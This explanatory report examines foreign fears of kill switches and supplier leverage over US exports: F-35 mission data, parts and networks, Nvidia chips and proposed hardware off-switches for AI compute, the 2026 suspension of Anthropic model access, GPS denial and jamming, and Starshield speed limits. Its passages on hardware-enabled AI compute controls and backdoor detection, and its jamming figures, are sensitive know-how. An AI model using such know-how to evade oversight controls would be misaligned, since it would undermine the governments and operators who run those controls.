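# Foreign buyers' fears of kill switches in US-supplied weapons and chips

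## What do buyers mean by a kill switch?

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner deliberately disable a product remotely. Foreign buyers of American weapons and AI chips fear that the United States may have one, or a less obvious way to weaken or track the products it has sold them. They worry mostly about Lockheed Martin's F-35 stealth fighter and about AI processors, especially those of Nvidia, a Californian chip designer. Sixteen military services fly about 1,100 F-35s. Older rumours about the jet revived in March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine.

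Both suppliers have issued flat denials. The F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that runs the programme, stated on 18 March 2025 that "There is no kill switch," in a message to foreign partners quoted at length in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025). On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had backdoors, which are hidden ways to bypass a product's normal access controls. Nvidia answered the same day that its products have none (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). The company's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* added that its chips should never have them.

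Neither statement settled the matter. The Pentagon addressed the question of a button but not the buyers' dependence on American support. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed with the denial in comments to Breaking Defense but added that an F-35 fleet without American maintenance, spare parts and computer networks "would quickly be hobbled". Nvidia was denying that its chips had hidden controls while US legislators discussed compulsory ones. In May 2025 members of Congress had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to make American chipmakers build location checks into export-controlled chips. Qian reported that the CAC raised the legislators' discussion.

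Buyers usually mean supplier leverage, which is broader than a kill switch and covers any power to weaken a product after sale, including by withholding updates, data, parts or signals.

### Who decides what a device will run

A phone's maker can keep some control over it after the sale through its software. Programmers write this software as readable source code, then convert it into instructions the phone runs. The lowest layer, called firmware, is stored in the device's own memory, starts first and controls the hardware directly. A modern car has firmware in its engine, brakes and door locks.

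When the maker releases an update, it attaches a digital signature, a number computed from the update and a secret signing key. The phone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. If anyone has changed even one character of the update, or signed it without the secret key, the check fails and the phone does not install it. This stops criminals, and also the owner, from loading their own software onto the phone unless the maker allows it.

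Attestation works in the opposite direction. The device sends an outsider a signed statement to prove its identity or what software it is running. Some banking apps use attestation to lock out phones whose owners have altered the operating system.

All of these are ordinary security measures, and whether one is a threat depends on who holds the keys and who chose the function. Nvidia draws the same distinction, arguing that "find my phone" and remote wipe are optional software under the user's control, whereas a kill switch in a chip would be like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The distinction is sound, but many functions fall between the two because the owner knows about them and cannot refuse them.

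### The forms of supplier leverage

The table lists seven forms. The timings are rough because they depend on the product's design, the buyer's stocks and whether the buyer is at war.

| Form | How it works | How fast it bites | Would the buyer notice? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | A command over a network stops the product or service | Seconds to hours, if the product is connected | Yes, though perhaps not who sent the command | Easily by the supplier; by the buyer only with its own software |
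| Expiring licence to operate | The product runs only with a current authorisation, which the supplier declines to renew | When the current licence runs out | Yes, and an open scheme gives the date in advance | Yes, by renewal |
| Withheld updates or data | The supplier stops sending software, repairs to flaws, or intelligence about threats | Weeks to years; faster in combat | The missing delivery, yes; the lost performance, perhaps only in a fight | Yes, once deliveries resume |
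| Withheld parts | The supplier stops shipping spares or repairing components | As stocks run down | Yes | Yes, but slowly, because repairs pile up |
| Denied signals | The supplier cuts, slows or restricts a satellite or network service | At once | The effect, yes; the cause, often not | Quickly by the supplier; the buyer needs another network |
| Weakened export version | The supplier removes or limits functions before delivery | From the first day | Yes if the limit is public; a hidden one may go unseen | Rarely, if the limit is in the hardware |
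| Covert reporting of location or use | A hidden function sends information to the supplier | At once, with no loss of function | Perhaps, by watching network traffic | The buyer can isolate the product but cannot recall the data |

The two denials address remote shutdown, and the clearest recent example of it is the suspension of two AI models. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic cut off all customers in order to comply (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Global access to Fable returned about two weeks later (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The shutdown required no hidden function, because customers rent the models as a service and never possess them. A jet in a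 Belgian hangar would be much harder to disable remotely, because its supplier would need both a disabling function inside the aircraft and a channel to trigger it.

If a product needs a licence that expires, the supplier can disable it without a trigger by not renewing the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through an AI chip, so that the chip works only with repeated outside authorisation. The chip sends out one-time random numbers, and the authority signs a licence valid only for those numbers, so the owner can't reuse an old one. The outgoing message is only about 10 kilobytes, but it may still worry operators of data centres that have no outside connection, since any outgoing channel could also carry their secrets.

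A supplier can weaken a complicated weapon by withholding updates, data and parts, without building anything into it, which is why denials of a kill switch do little to calm buyers. The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025) compares a jet without updates to an old smartphone, which still makes calls but loses its more advanced functions. Winslow Wheeler, who worked on defence in Congress for three decades, told Dazio and Copp (2025), in *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim*, that delayed updates could make a whole fleet inoperable. The two views differ partly over what counts as inoperable, since an aircraft can be fit to fly but unfit to fight. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* offers a rule of thumb that fits both: the more advanced the system, the faster it degrades without support.

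A weakened export version has its limits built in before delivery. One public example is the H20, a chip that Nvidia launched for China in 2023 after Washington had barred the sale of its more advanced ones. Chinese buyers knew they were getting a less capable chip, but they could not tell from the specifications whether it also contained undisclosed features.

### The problem of proof

No number of failed searches can prove that a weapon or chip has no hidden function, though a single working example would prove that it has one. Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 128-bit number. There are 2^128 possible numbers, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Inspecting the design works better but is slow. The F-35 runs on more than eight million lines of code, according to The Aviationist, and a backdoor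 can look like an ordinary programming mistake. The next update may also replace the code that inspectors approved.

With hardware, the buyer also has to trust that the factory built what the drawings show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how rival states might check each other's AI activity, lists distrusted designers and manufacturers among the "severe, unsolved" problems of chip security. Likewise, outsiders could trust the security of the proposed off-switch only after a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and how the keys got into the chip.

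Belgium's chief of defence said of a kill switch in the F-35, "We have no indication that this is possible". That reports an absence of evidence, whereas the Swiss defence department said it was impossible to block the aircraft from outside. TWZ, which quotes both, also found no evidence of a dedicated switch in any F-35. The officials' statements carry some weight, since buyers' air forces know the jet far better than the people spreading the rumour do. But both countries had already chosen the aircraft and had reason to defend the choice.

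A stronger argument against a secret switch is that building or using one would hurt the seller. TWZ points out that grounding a customer's jets through their computer network, if feasible at all, would breach the contract and could endanger the rest of the fleet. Nvidia argues that a kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. If a switch were discovered, the jet maker or chipmaker could lose customers everywhere. These risks make a hidden switch unlikely, though a government might accept them in a grave crisis. They also have little bearing on withholding parts or updates, which requires no secrecy.

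Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, as proof that backdoors fail. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government access through key escrow, an arrangement under which a third party stores copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. But a foreign buyer could just as easily conclude from the episode that the American government has wanted a backdoor before.

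Buyers may know that a system has stopped working properly without knowing why. In October 2026 Ukrainian troops found, overnight and without warning, that moving terminals on Starshield, the military-grade version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, lost their connection above a certain speed. They had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, later said that the company had throttled Starlink in Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*. He denied responsibility for the Starshield problem and pointed to the US government. By mid-November soldiers were still reporting a cap of 160 kilometres per hour, and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that SpaceX had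 denied any restriction and spoken of "some kind of technical issue". Zelensky did not believe it, and Washington had made no public comment, wrote Cook (2026) in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*. Ukraine could not establish whether it faced a technical fault, a company's decision or a government's order, each of which would require a different response.

Even a sincere promise gives buyers limited assurance. The Joint Program Office wrote that it "remain[s] committed" to supporting every F-35 user, but this describes the intention of the present office under the present administration. A company's promise is weaker still, because the company must obey its government. The order to Anthropic shows how little warning there may be. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology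 or source code is transferred. On 12 June 2026 it treated such access as an export and demanded a licence for every foreign person in the world, including citizens of allied states. The law firm Mayer Brown calls the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One customer with employees in Canada has sued.

Nick Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Europeans drew the wrong lesson from the order. He sees it as a hasty reaction to an alleged way to bypass the models' safeguards, and argues that a White House bent on coercing allies has less self-destructive tools. The quick reversal supports that reading, but the motive made no practical difference to customers who lost the service. Reiners also reports that when the European Union's most senior digital official asked Washington for guaranteed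 access to American chips and models, Washington did not give even an informal guarantee.

Company policy can also change. In its blog post, Nvidia defended monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips over the internet. The checks serve audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department body that runs export controls. Fleet Intelligence is neither hidden nor a kill switch, so Nvidia's 2025 denial still holds, but these buyers will have to consent to the software to get Nvidia's chips.

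### Why exporters want control after the sale

The exporter's main worry with chips is diversion, in which an approved buyer passes them to someone the exporter has barred. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the United States is mainly concerned about certain uses of AI chips in China and a handful of other countries, but has extended its restrictions to several more because it fears re-export or access by Chinese entities. Many buyers there would like to prove that they are complying, and a hardware check could help them. This is the best argument for an importer to accept such a control, since it may otherwise be unable to buy the chips.

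A regulator can detect that a chip has been diverted without being able to switch it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Detecting diversion requires only monitoring or verification. Enforcement becomes attractive once the chip is somewhere inspectors and courts cannot reach.

Secrecy matters more with weapons. To protect the F-35's technology, US rules reserve certain tasks for US citizens and bar foreign operators from conducting independent tests outside the continental United States. Because of export controls, many of the jet's electronic boxes arrive sealed and must go back to designated facilities for repair. These rules would exist even if Washington had never thought of coercing an ally, but they still leave allies dependent on the United States.

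Exporters also want to restrict who uses their technology and how. Musk accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian network for lethal attacks. The Commerce Department justified its order to Anthropic partly by citing the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models.

A control built for one of these purposes can usually serve another. A mechanism that can stop a smuggled chip in Shenzhen could also stop a lawfully bought one in Frankfurt, so the buyer has to judge what a future American government might do with it. Exporters also have a reason for restraint, because customers can buy elsewhere. Reiners notes that the Trump administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 because it reasoned that tighter limits would only hand the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival.

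## Can the United States ground or weaken an ally's F-35?

On the public evidence, the United States cannot shut down an ally's F-35 by remote command, but it could make the ally's fleet steadily less useful by withholding support. How quickly that would happen is uncertain, because no country already flying the jet at home is known to have lost American support.

### The rumour and the replies

In March 2025 Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German defence contractor Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that the long-alleged kill switch in the F-35 was "more than just a rumor", according to SOFX, a defence news site. He added that it would be much easier to ground the jet through its mission planning system. No evidence of a kill switch has emerged. There is much better evidence for supplier leverage, which would include shutting an ally out of mission planning.

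The official replies differed in what they denied. On 5 March General Frederik Vansina, the Belgian chief of defence, supported his cautious denial by saying that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". But in the same answer, quoted by TWZ, he said that the programme depended on spare parts circulating between user countries.

The Swiss defence department (VBS) went further on 7 March. Besides ruling out remote control and outside blocking, it said that Switzerland needed nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. In the full statement, reproduced in Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, the department conceded that Switzerland could be completely independent of foreign manufacturers only if it developed every system and component itself, which it called unrealistic. It did not discuss what would happen if the United States stopped sending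 parts.

Lockheed Martin emailed journalists on 8 March to point them to the Belgian and Swiss statements. These were weak support, since the manufacturer knows the jet's software far better than either customer. On 10 March the F-35 Joint Program Office answered TWZ's questions about US authority and procedures for disconnecting a country from parts of the programme. It said agreements "ensure all F-35 operators have the necessary capabilities" to run their aircraft, but described no procedure. Eight days later it flatly denied that there was a kill switch.

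### Mission data files

An F-35 pilot tries to find enemy radars while using the jet's own radar as little as possible, because transmitting can reveal the aircraft's position. The jet's sensors pick up a signal, and its computer compares it with the mission data file, a library of known radars, other emitters and targets. If the computer finds a match, the pilot learns what is out there and how to counter it. Planners also use the data to draw the "blue line", the crews' name for a route into enemy territory that keeps the jet as hard to detect as possible. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by The Aviationist, calls the file the F-35's "electronic battle manual".

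The library goes out of date as opponents move their radars, change how they transmit or bring in new models. After a mission, the air force downloads what the sensors recorded, and analysts use it to correct the library. A laboratory then tests the new version on real aircraft electronics. Britain and Australia jointly funded a laboratory for this work, and AIN (2020) reported when it opened that ground crews load the finished library from a portable hard drive before a flight.

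That laboratory, like those of most other foreign users, is at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *F-35 Partner Support Complex*, published by the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, gives the staff numbers. The Australian, Canadian and British laboratory, often called ACURL, had 40 British and 20 Australian military staff and 30 Americans. A laboratory for Norway and Italy had 15 staff from those countries and 35 Americans. Another 40 Americans served all the other foreign buyers. In all, 105 of the 180 staff were American, although the foreign customers paid the whole cost.

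The Australian, Canadian and British laboratory has since become a military unit, 80 Squadron, according to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*. In May 2026 the American 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron took over the wider complex's work for allies (DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026)). The work stayed in Florida after both changes.

Allied staff have real expertise. Aronson reported for the US Air Force, in *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, that Italy completed its first mission data file on its own. But it did so as a member of the complex, which Farr describes in *Eglin activates F-35 Partner Support Complex* as a US-owned facility. After a quarrel, an ally could bring home its specialists but not the laboratory, and American secrecy rules already bar it from testing independently at home.

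Without new files, the jet still flies and its sensors still work. The ally keeps the last file it received, and since crews load it from a drive, Washington has no obvious way to take it back. But the ally can no longer correct the file. This would matter little for escorting a stray airliner. In a war, according to Sweetman, updates have to be "rapid and frequent", and a jet with an old file may fail to recognise a radar or fly too close to it. Officials have also described the file as essential. When the United States delivered mission data for Norway's first home-based jets, *53rd Wing delivers F-35 mission data file to Norway* said the data enabled the aircraft to carry out its primary missions.

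### ALIS, ODIN and the data they send

ALIS, the Autonomic Logistics Information System, is the F-35's original logistics and maintenance network. Lockheed Martin built it, and the Pentagon is replacing it with ODIN, the Operational Data Integrated Network. Squadrons use the network to order parts, look up repair instructions, manage work orders, and plan and review missions.

The Aviationist points out that neither system connects to the aircraft's operational controls, so losing access would not stop a jet from taking off. TWZ considers the loss more serious because mission data also passes through the network on its way to the jet. The two accounts are compatible, since a pilot could still fly but the squadron would have to find another way to plan missions and organise repairs. How well it managed would depend on what it had stored locally.

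The network is also the most plausible route to something like a kill switch. TWZ has warned that attackers could use it to spread false information or disrupt some F-35 operations. The idea that Washington could do the same to an ally remains speculation, and nobody has publicly shown that such an attack could ground a fleet. An ally that suspected an attack could disconnect from the network, but it would lose the services it needed.

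Allies objected to the ALIS network years before the 2025 rumour, mainly because they worried that it showed the US military and Lockheed Martin when and where their jets were flying. Pentagon documents obtained by Insinna (2019) for *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* recorded that at least two unnamed countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data unless the United States dealt with the problem. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who then led the programme, said that no partner had ever made such a threat to him, though they may have made it to someone else.

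In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $26 million contract for a data management system that would let each country control more tightly what data it sent. Winter said in 2019 that countries with F-35s had received it. The Swiss defence department wrote in its *Faktenblatt Air2030* (2023) that Switzerland itself decides what data it exchanges with Lockheed Martin and other air forces.

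The episode suggests that the allies have some influence, since they complained and got a change. But the company whose access worried them also built the filter, and sending less data does not make a country less dependent on what it receives.

### Spare parts and depot repair

The United States and its foreign customers share one pool of spare parts, which the Joint Program Office manages through contractors. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, describes a worldwide network of manufacturers, repair depots and warehouses. In 2012 the programme decided that the US government would own every part not installed on an aircraft, so a spare in an allied warehouse may be American property. In a serious dispute, possession would probably matter more than ownership, because the ally could install the parts it held and Washington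 could only withhold further deliveries.

The pool also limits what allies can do with the parts they make. In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), a case about British components that Israel could use in its F-35s, the High Court allowed Britain to continue licensing exports to the pool. It found that Britain could keep its components from Israel only by suspending all its exports to the programme, according to Verfassungsblog's *On the “Whims of Foreign Courts”* (2025). Britain thus has some leverage over the F-35, but using it would hurt every operator, including its own air force. The United States can be more selective, as it showed in 2019 when it expelled Turkey from the programme and withheld parts and equipment, as well as aircraft that Turkey had already paid for.

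A stock of spares keeps a fleet flying for a while, and mechanics can take working parts from grounded jets. There is almost no way to buy parts elsewhere. TWZ considers even smuggling them extremely difficult, if not impossible, because the components are so complex and must be made to such fine tolerances.

Depot repair covers work that a squadron cannot do at its own base. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, have kept important rights to the technical data, which lets them limit where this work is done. Buyers' own staff can continue routine servicing, but they generally do not know how to repair the sealed electronic boxes, and the jet's stealthy skin needs specialised facilities. Israel has negotiated the right to do its own depot maintenance, but it still needs parts from abroad.

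American mechanics face a milder version of the same restriction. GAO reports that they lack the technical data to repair some significant corrosion without contractors. This suggests that many of the limits on allies came from commercial decisions about who owns the data, and that Washington could not quickly remove all of them.

### Software updates and the "jailbreak" remark

The United States manages the F-35's software updates, but a jet that stops receiving them becomes outdated only gradually. Similarly, the Swiss department said that the American AMRAAM air-to-air missile remains operational without optional upgrades.

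New jets are more exposed to a cut-off because they may arrive before their software is ready. The programme's latest package of computer hardware and software, Technology Refresh 3, was running about three years late in 2025, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026). Jets with the package could at first make only basic training flights. By mid-2026 they still could not fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. The delay was not meant to punish the jets' owners, but it left them more vulnerable than allies with older jets, who would at least start a cut-off with working software.

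In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested that buyers might be able to escape American control of the F-35's software. He told the radio station BNR that "you can jailbreak an F-35" just like an iPhone, but declined to say more. Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's restrictions so that it can run unapproved software. The remark drew wide attention because the Netherlands flies no other fighter.

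The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) called the claim impossible to verify from outside. Its follow-up, *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026), argued that the jet's cybersecurity design, cryptography and need for continuing support strictly limit any such attempt. Without a demonstration, Tuinman's remark is poor evidence that an ally could jailbreak the jet. Even a successful attempt would not produce spare parts or fresh intelligence about enemy radars. TechSpot reports that Tuinman also argued that an F-35 without updates would still be better than other types of fighter. That claim is more plausible and may well be true at first, but it becomes less likely each year.

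### How far American jets depend on support

The US fleet shows how much readiness depends on support, even when nobody is withholding it. GAO uses the mission capable rate, which is the percentage of time that jets held by F-35 units can fly and perform at least one of their missions, and the full mission capable rate, which is the percentage of time that they can perform all of them. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the mission capable rate fell from 67 to 44 per cent and the full mission capable rate fell from 38 to 25 per cent.

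Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline to scarce parts, corrosion work and late software for new aircraft. In a 2024 review, the Joint Program Office had blamed slow depot repairs and difficulty in buying parts, and found that the Pentagon had for years underestimated how many spares the fleet needed. Money alone will not solve this quickly, because suppliers could not meet demand for 48 parts, according to a 2025 Lockheed Martin study. GAO had already identified some of those parts, such as the canopy, as leading causes of grounded aircraft.

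The office wants to raise the mission capable rate by 36 percentage points, to 80 per cent, by 2030, and needs an extra $13.7 billion to do so. It estimates that if the armed services provided only 66 per cent of the required funding, the gain would be about 14 points smaller. This preliminary estimate is for a fleet that would still be receiving parts, software and repairs, and the effect of a complete cut-off would be far more severe.

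These figures may not apply directly to allies, because the American rates include the new jets waiting for software and a small foreign fleet with generous stocks might do better. They show that the F-35 is unusually sensitive to delays in support, but not how fast an isolated fleet would decline.

### A fleet without American support

A hypothetical European air force has 36 F-35As, the number Switzerland ordered. Its readiness is assumed to match the American rates for 2025, so at any moment about 16 jets can perform at least one of their missions and nine can perform all of them. The United States then stops sending parts, updates and mission data, closes its depots to the country and blocks access to ALIS and ODIN.

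After a day, about 16 jets can still fly. They carry the latest mission data and their weapons still work. The squadron has lost its normal ordering and planning system, and its specialists in Florida have lost their laboratory. It is well documented that the aircraft can fly without the network. According to TWZ, Washington might also block the satellite communications that the jets use over long distances, and the effect would be immediate.

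After a month's cutoff, the number of flyable jets would depend mainly on the spares in the country's own warehouses. In peacetime the air force could probably still patrol its airspace much as before. In a war it would fly more, use up parts faster and meet radars that had changed since its last mission data file. It might have a dozen jets able to take off, but a commander would want to send few of them against modern air defences. This is an estimate, since no operator has been through such a cutoff.

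Switzerland has published the most useful figure for a longer period. In its 2023 fact sheet, the VBS, the Swiss defence department, wrote that the country could keep control of its airspace and continue training for at least six months with its borders completely closed and no parts moving in or out. That is considerably more optimistic than TWZ's judgement that a fleet without American support would quickly start to become unusable. But the Swiss figure was a plan, and the department that published it had chosen the jets and not yet received them. The figure covers a halt in parts, and the fact sheet does not mention the loss of mission data or computer networks. Controlling one's own airspace is also easier than attacking a well-defended target.

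The number of jets still flying after a year depends on how fast they fail once the spares run out. If the spares last six months, as the Swiss planned, and readiness holds until then, an air force that then loses one jet a month to a part it cannot replace would have 10 of the 16 left at the end of the year. If it loses two a month, it would have four. Both rates are hypothetical, because no government has published a real one. Taking parts from the 20 jets already out of service would slow the decline, but would not help with a component that wears out on every aircraft. Any jets still flying would have year-old software and threat data.

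The country would keep some ability to police its skies for months, but its ability to fight a capable enemy could fall within weeks. An air force could reduce the danger by buying more spares before a crisis and storing as much technical data as its contracts allowed, but it could not stockpile next year's mission data.

### Would Washington do it?

In an interview reported in Ukrinform's *Pistorius rules out possibility of US 'kill switch' for F-35 jets*, the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, argued that Washington would never take the risk. If an American manufacturer disabled the jets or stopped updating them, he said, it would be the end of US arms exports, whoever was in power. Germany has ordered 35 F-35s, so he had reason to reassure the public, but such a move could alarm many other customers too, since Lockheed Martin expects about 600 or more F-35s to be based in Europe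 by 2035.

Tuinman made a related argument, that the F-35 is a shared product on which the Americans also depend. He was wrong to say that the British make its engines, since Pratt & Whitney supplies the engine for every version. But British companies do make other components, and an ally that supplies parts could stop exporting them in retaliation. That would hurt the United States, which already has trouble finding enough parts.

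Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 programme is the closest precedent. Turkey had helped build the jet, and the programme continued to attract buyers after the United States removed it. That weakens the claim that excluding an ally must ruin the F-35's reputation. But Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system, other partners supported the decision, and the Turkish air force had not taken delivery of its jets. Disabling aircraft that an ally was relying on for its defence would alarm buyers much more. Washington's 2025 pause in aid to Ukraine shows that it will sometimes withhold support during a war, although Ukraine had no F-35s.

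Existing customers would also find it hard to punish the United States quickly. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimates that creating a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and vast investment. Until then, Britain would still need American parts for its jets, even if it objected to how its neighbour was treated. Washington would lose future orders long before it lost existing customers. Pistorius's argument is therefore persuasive for a government that cares about arms sales over decades, but less so for one focused on an immediate dispute.

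Bronk also thinks the focus on the F-35 can be misleading. In comments quoted by TWZ, he wrote that a country that expects to rely on the United States for targeting, long-range communications, reconnaissance and munitions would be in trouble whatever aircraft it flew. He is right about countries that plan to fight only alongside the Americans. A government that wants to be able to act without them would have to reduce several dependencies, of which the F-35 is among the slowest to replace.

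The risk to Washington's reputation protects allies better against an open cut-off than against quiet delay. Parts already arrive late, and the Pentagon cannot fully account for the spares it owns. If an ally's orders began to slip down the queue, its officials might not be able to tell whether the cause was deliberate policy or an ordinary shortage. Partner governments do not receive all the American audits that could help them judge. In 2026 the Pentagon blocked publication of GAO's annual report on F-35 production for the first time in more than two decades, and in September a British minister told Parliament that his department had not seen it, as Allison reported.

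## Has the United States cut off or limited signals that others depend on?

The United States has acknowledged at least two cases in which it limited signals or data that foreigners depended on. Until 2000 it deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate worldwide, and in March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. Ukraine reported a third case in October and November 2026, when Starshield, its military satellite internet service, began to fail above a certain speed. There is good evidence that somebody set a limit, but nobody has admitted ordering it.

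A supplier can cut off some services more selectively than others, depending on how they work. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone, like a radio station, and their operator cannot tell who is listening. A satellite internet terminal must log on and send signals back, so the company can refuse service to a single terminal, every terminal in one area, or any terminal moving above a chosen speed.

### How a government can deny GPS

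The US military operates the Global Positioning System (GPS). Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs four satellites because it must calculate three coordinates and correct its own cheap clock. Light travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even a tiny error in the broadcast time makes the calculated position wrong.

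Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, under a policy called Selective Availability. It varied the signal's timing so that a position could be wrong by about 100 metres, while American and some allied forces had receivers that could remove the error. The civilian signal was still accurate enough for a ship crossing an ocean, but a weapon guided by it would often miss.

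President Bill Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000 and said that civilian receivers would become up to ten times more accurate. By then the policy was achieving little, because a ground station that knew its own location could measure the error and broadcast a correction, and the US Coast Guard was itself doing this for ships. Clinton also said that the United States had shown it could deny GPS in a particular region if its security was threatened.

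In 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of satellites, GPS III, would not have the feature. The operator still controls what the satellites send, so it could presumably falsify the data in some other way or stop transmitting, but it would struggle to limit either step to one country. A GPS satellite orbits at about 20,000 kilometres and is visible from more than a third of the Earth's surface, so an error meant for one country would also affect its neighbours, as well as airliners and phone networks that rely on the signal.

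The encrypted military signal gives Washington a more selective tool. The satellites broadcast it alongside the civilian signal, but only receivers loaded with secret keys can use it. The keys expire, and the United States decides which allies get new ones. An ally that stopped receiving keys would have to rely on the civilian signal. It could still determine its position, but its weapons would be easier to jam and to fool with counterfeit signals.

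Jamming works because GPS signals are very faint when they reach the ground, at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A one-watt transmitter 10 kilometres away, with a clear line of sight and simple antennas at both ends, delivers about 2 × 10⁻¹² watts, more than 10,000 times as much. The power received falls with the square of the distance, so at 100 kilometres the jamming signal would still be more than 100 times stronger. Receivers can filter out some of this interference, and military ones do this better than phones. Any country can build a jammer, and Russian forces use them heavily in Ukraine.

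If the United States wanted to deny civilian GPS in a war zone today, it would most likely jam the signal locally. It could downgrade a single ally's access by withholding encryption keys. It could also conceivably introduce a new worldwide error, but that would hurt Americans along with everyone else.

### The Kargil story and the rival systems

People in India often say that Washington refused Indian forces GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan in the mountains of Kashmir, but this story is weak evidence of denial. Nobody needs permission to receive the civilian signal, which in 1999 carried the same deliberate error everywhere. If Washington did refuse something, it was more likely access to the encrypted signal or other help, such as precise survey data. The story cannot count as a case of the United States switching off GPS unless a document or a participant's account shows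 what India asked for.

Several governments nevertheless decided not to depend on a system that a foreign military controlled. The European Union presents its own system, Galileo, as a civilian-run service that gives Europe independence in satellite navigation. China's government wrote in a 2016 white paper that it had built BeiDou independently, for both national security and economic development. India's space agency describes NavIC, which covers India and the surrounding region, as a way to meet the country's positioning and timing needs. All three systems have an encrypted or restricted service for government users in addition to the open one, so each government controls access to its own military signal.

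These purposes are precautionary and do not show that Washington had cut anyone off. The systems have still reduced American leverage, because an ordinary phone now combines signals from several of them and would keep working if GPS disappeared. Having several systems gives less protection against jamming, since they broadcast on the same or neighbouring frequencies and one jammer can drown out several at once. A country that owns a system also takes on the risk of technical faults, such as the repeated failures of the atomic clocks on NavIC's satellites.

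### The 2025 intelligence pause

Intelligence is easier to withhold than GPS because the supplier sends it to a particular customer. On 5 March 2025, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. It had suspended military aid two days earlier, after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky. On 11 March, after talks with Ukraine in Saudi Arabia, the United States agreed to lift both measures.

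The effect on HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, is less certain. HIMARS fires guided rockets at coordinates that its crew enters. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2023 that they relied on coordinates supplied or confirmed by the United States for most HIMARS strikes. The press reported in March 2025 that this help had stopped. The launchers still worked, and crews could fire at targets Ukraine had found by other means, but they would have had fewer targets deep behind the front and less confidence in them.

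The jamming equipment on Ukraine's F-16 fighters, like the F-35, needs new data when Russian radars change. The US Air Force said in 2024 that its specialists had reprogrammed the equipment for Ukraine. Press reports during the pause said that this support had ended too. That would have made the jammers less effective over time, but it would not have switched them off or grounded the jets.

Officials confirmed the pause, and Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukraine's access to a programme that supplies commercial satellite images. The claims about HIMARS and the F-16 are plausible, given how both weapons work, but they rest on press accounts. The pause was too short to show how much either weapon's performance would have declined.

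### Starshield's speed limits

Ukraine uses both Starlink and Starshield, and officials often don't distinguish between them. Starlink, the commercial service, supports battlefield communications and logistics, while Ukraine gets Starshield through an agreement with the US government, according to *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026). Starshield relies on Starlink's satellites, and its biggest customer is the Pentagon, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. SpaceX is therefore technically able to limit Ukraine's service, while Washington holds the contract.

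Ukraine had benefited from this kind of control in February 2026, when a registration system cut off Starlink terminals in the country that were not on an approved list. Russian units that had been using Starlink lost their connections. The measure also showed how precisely SpaceX could separate one user from another on the same battlefield.

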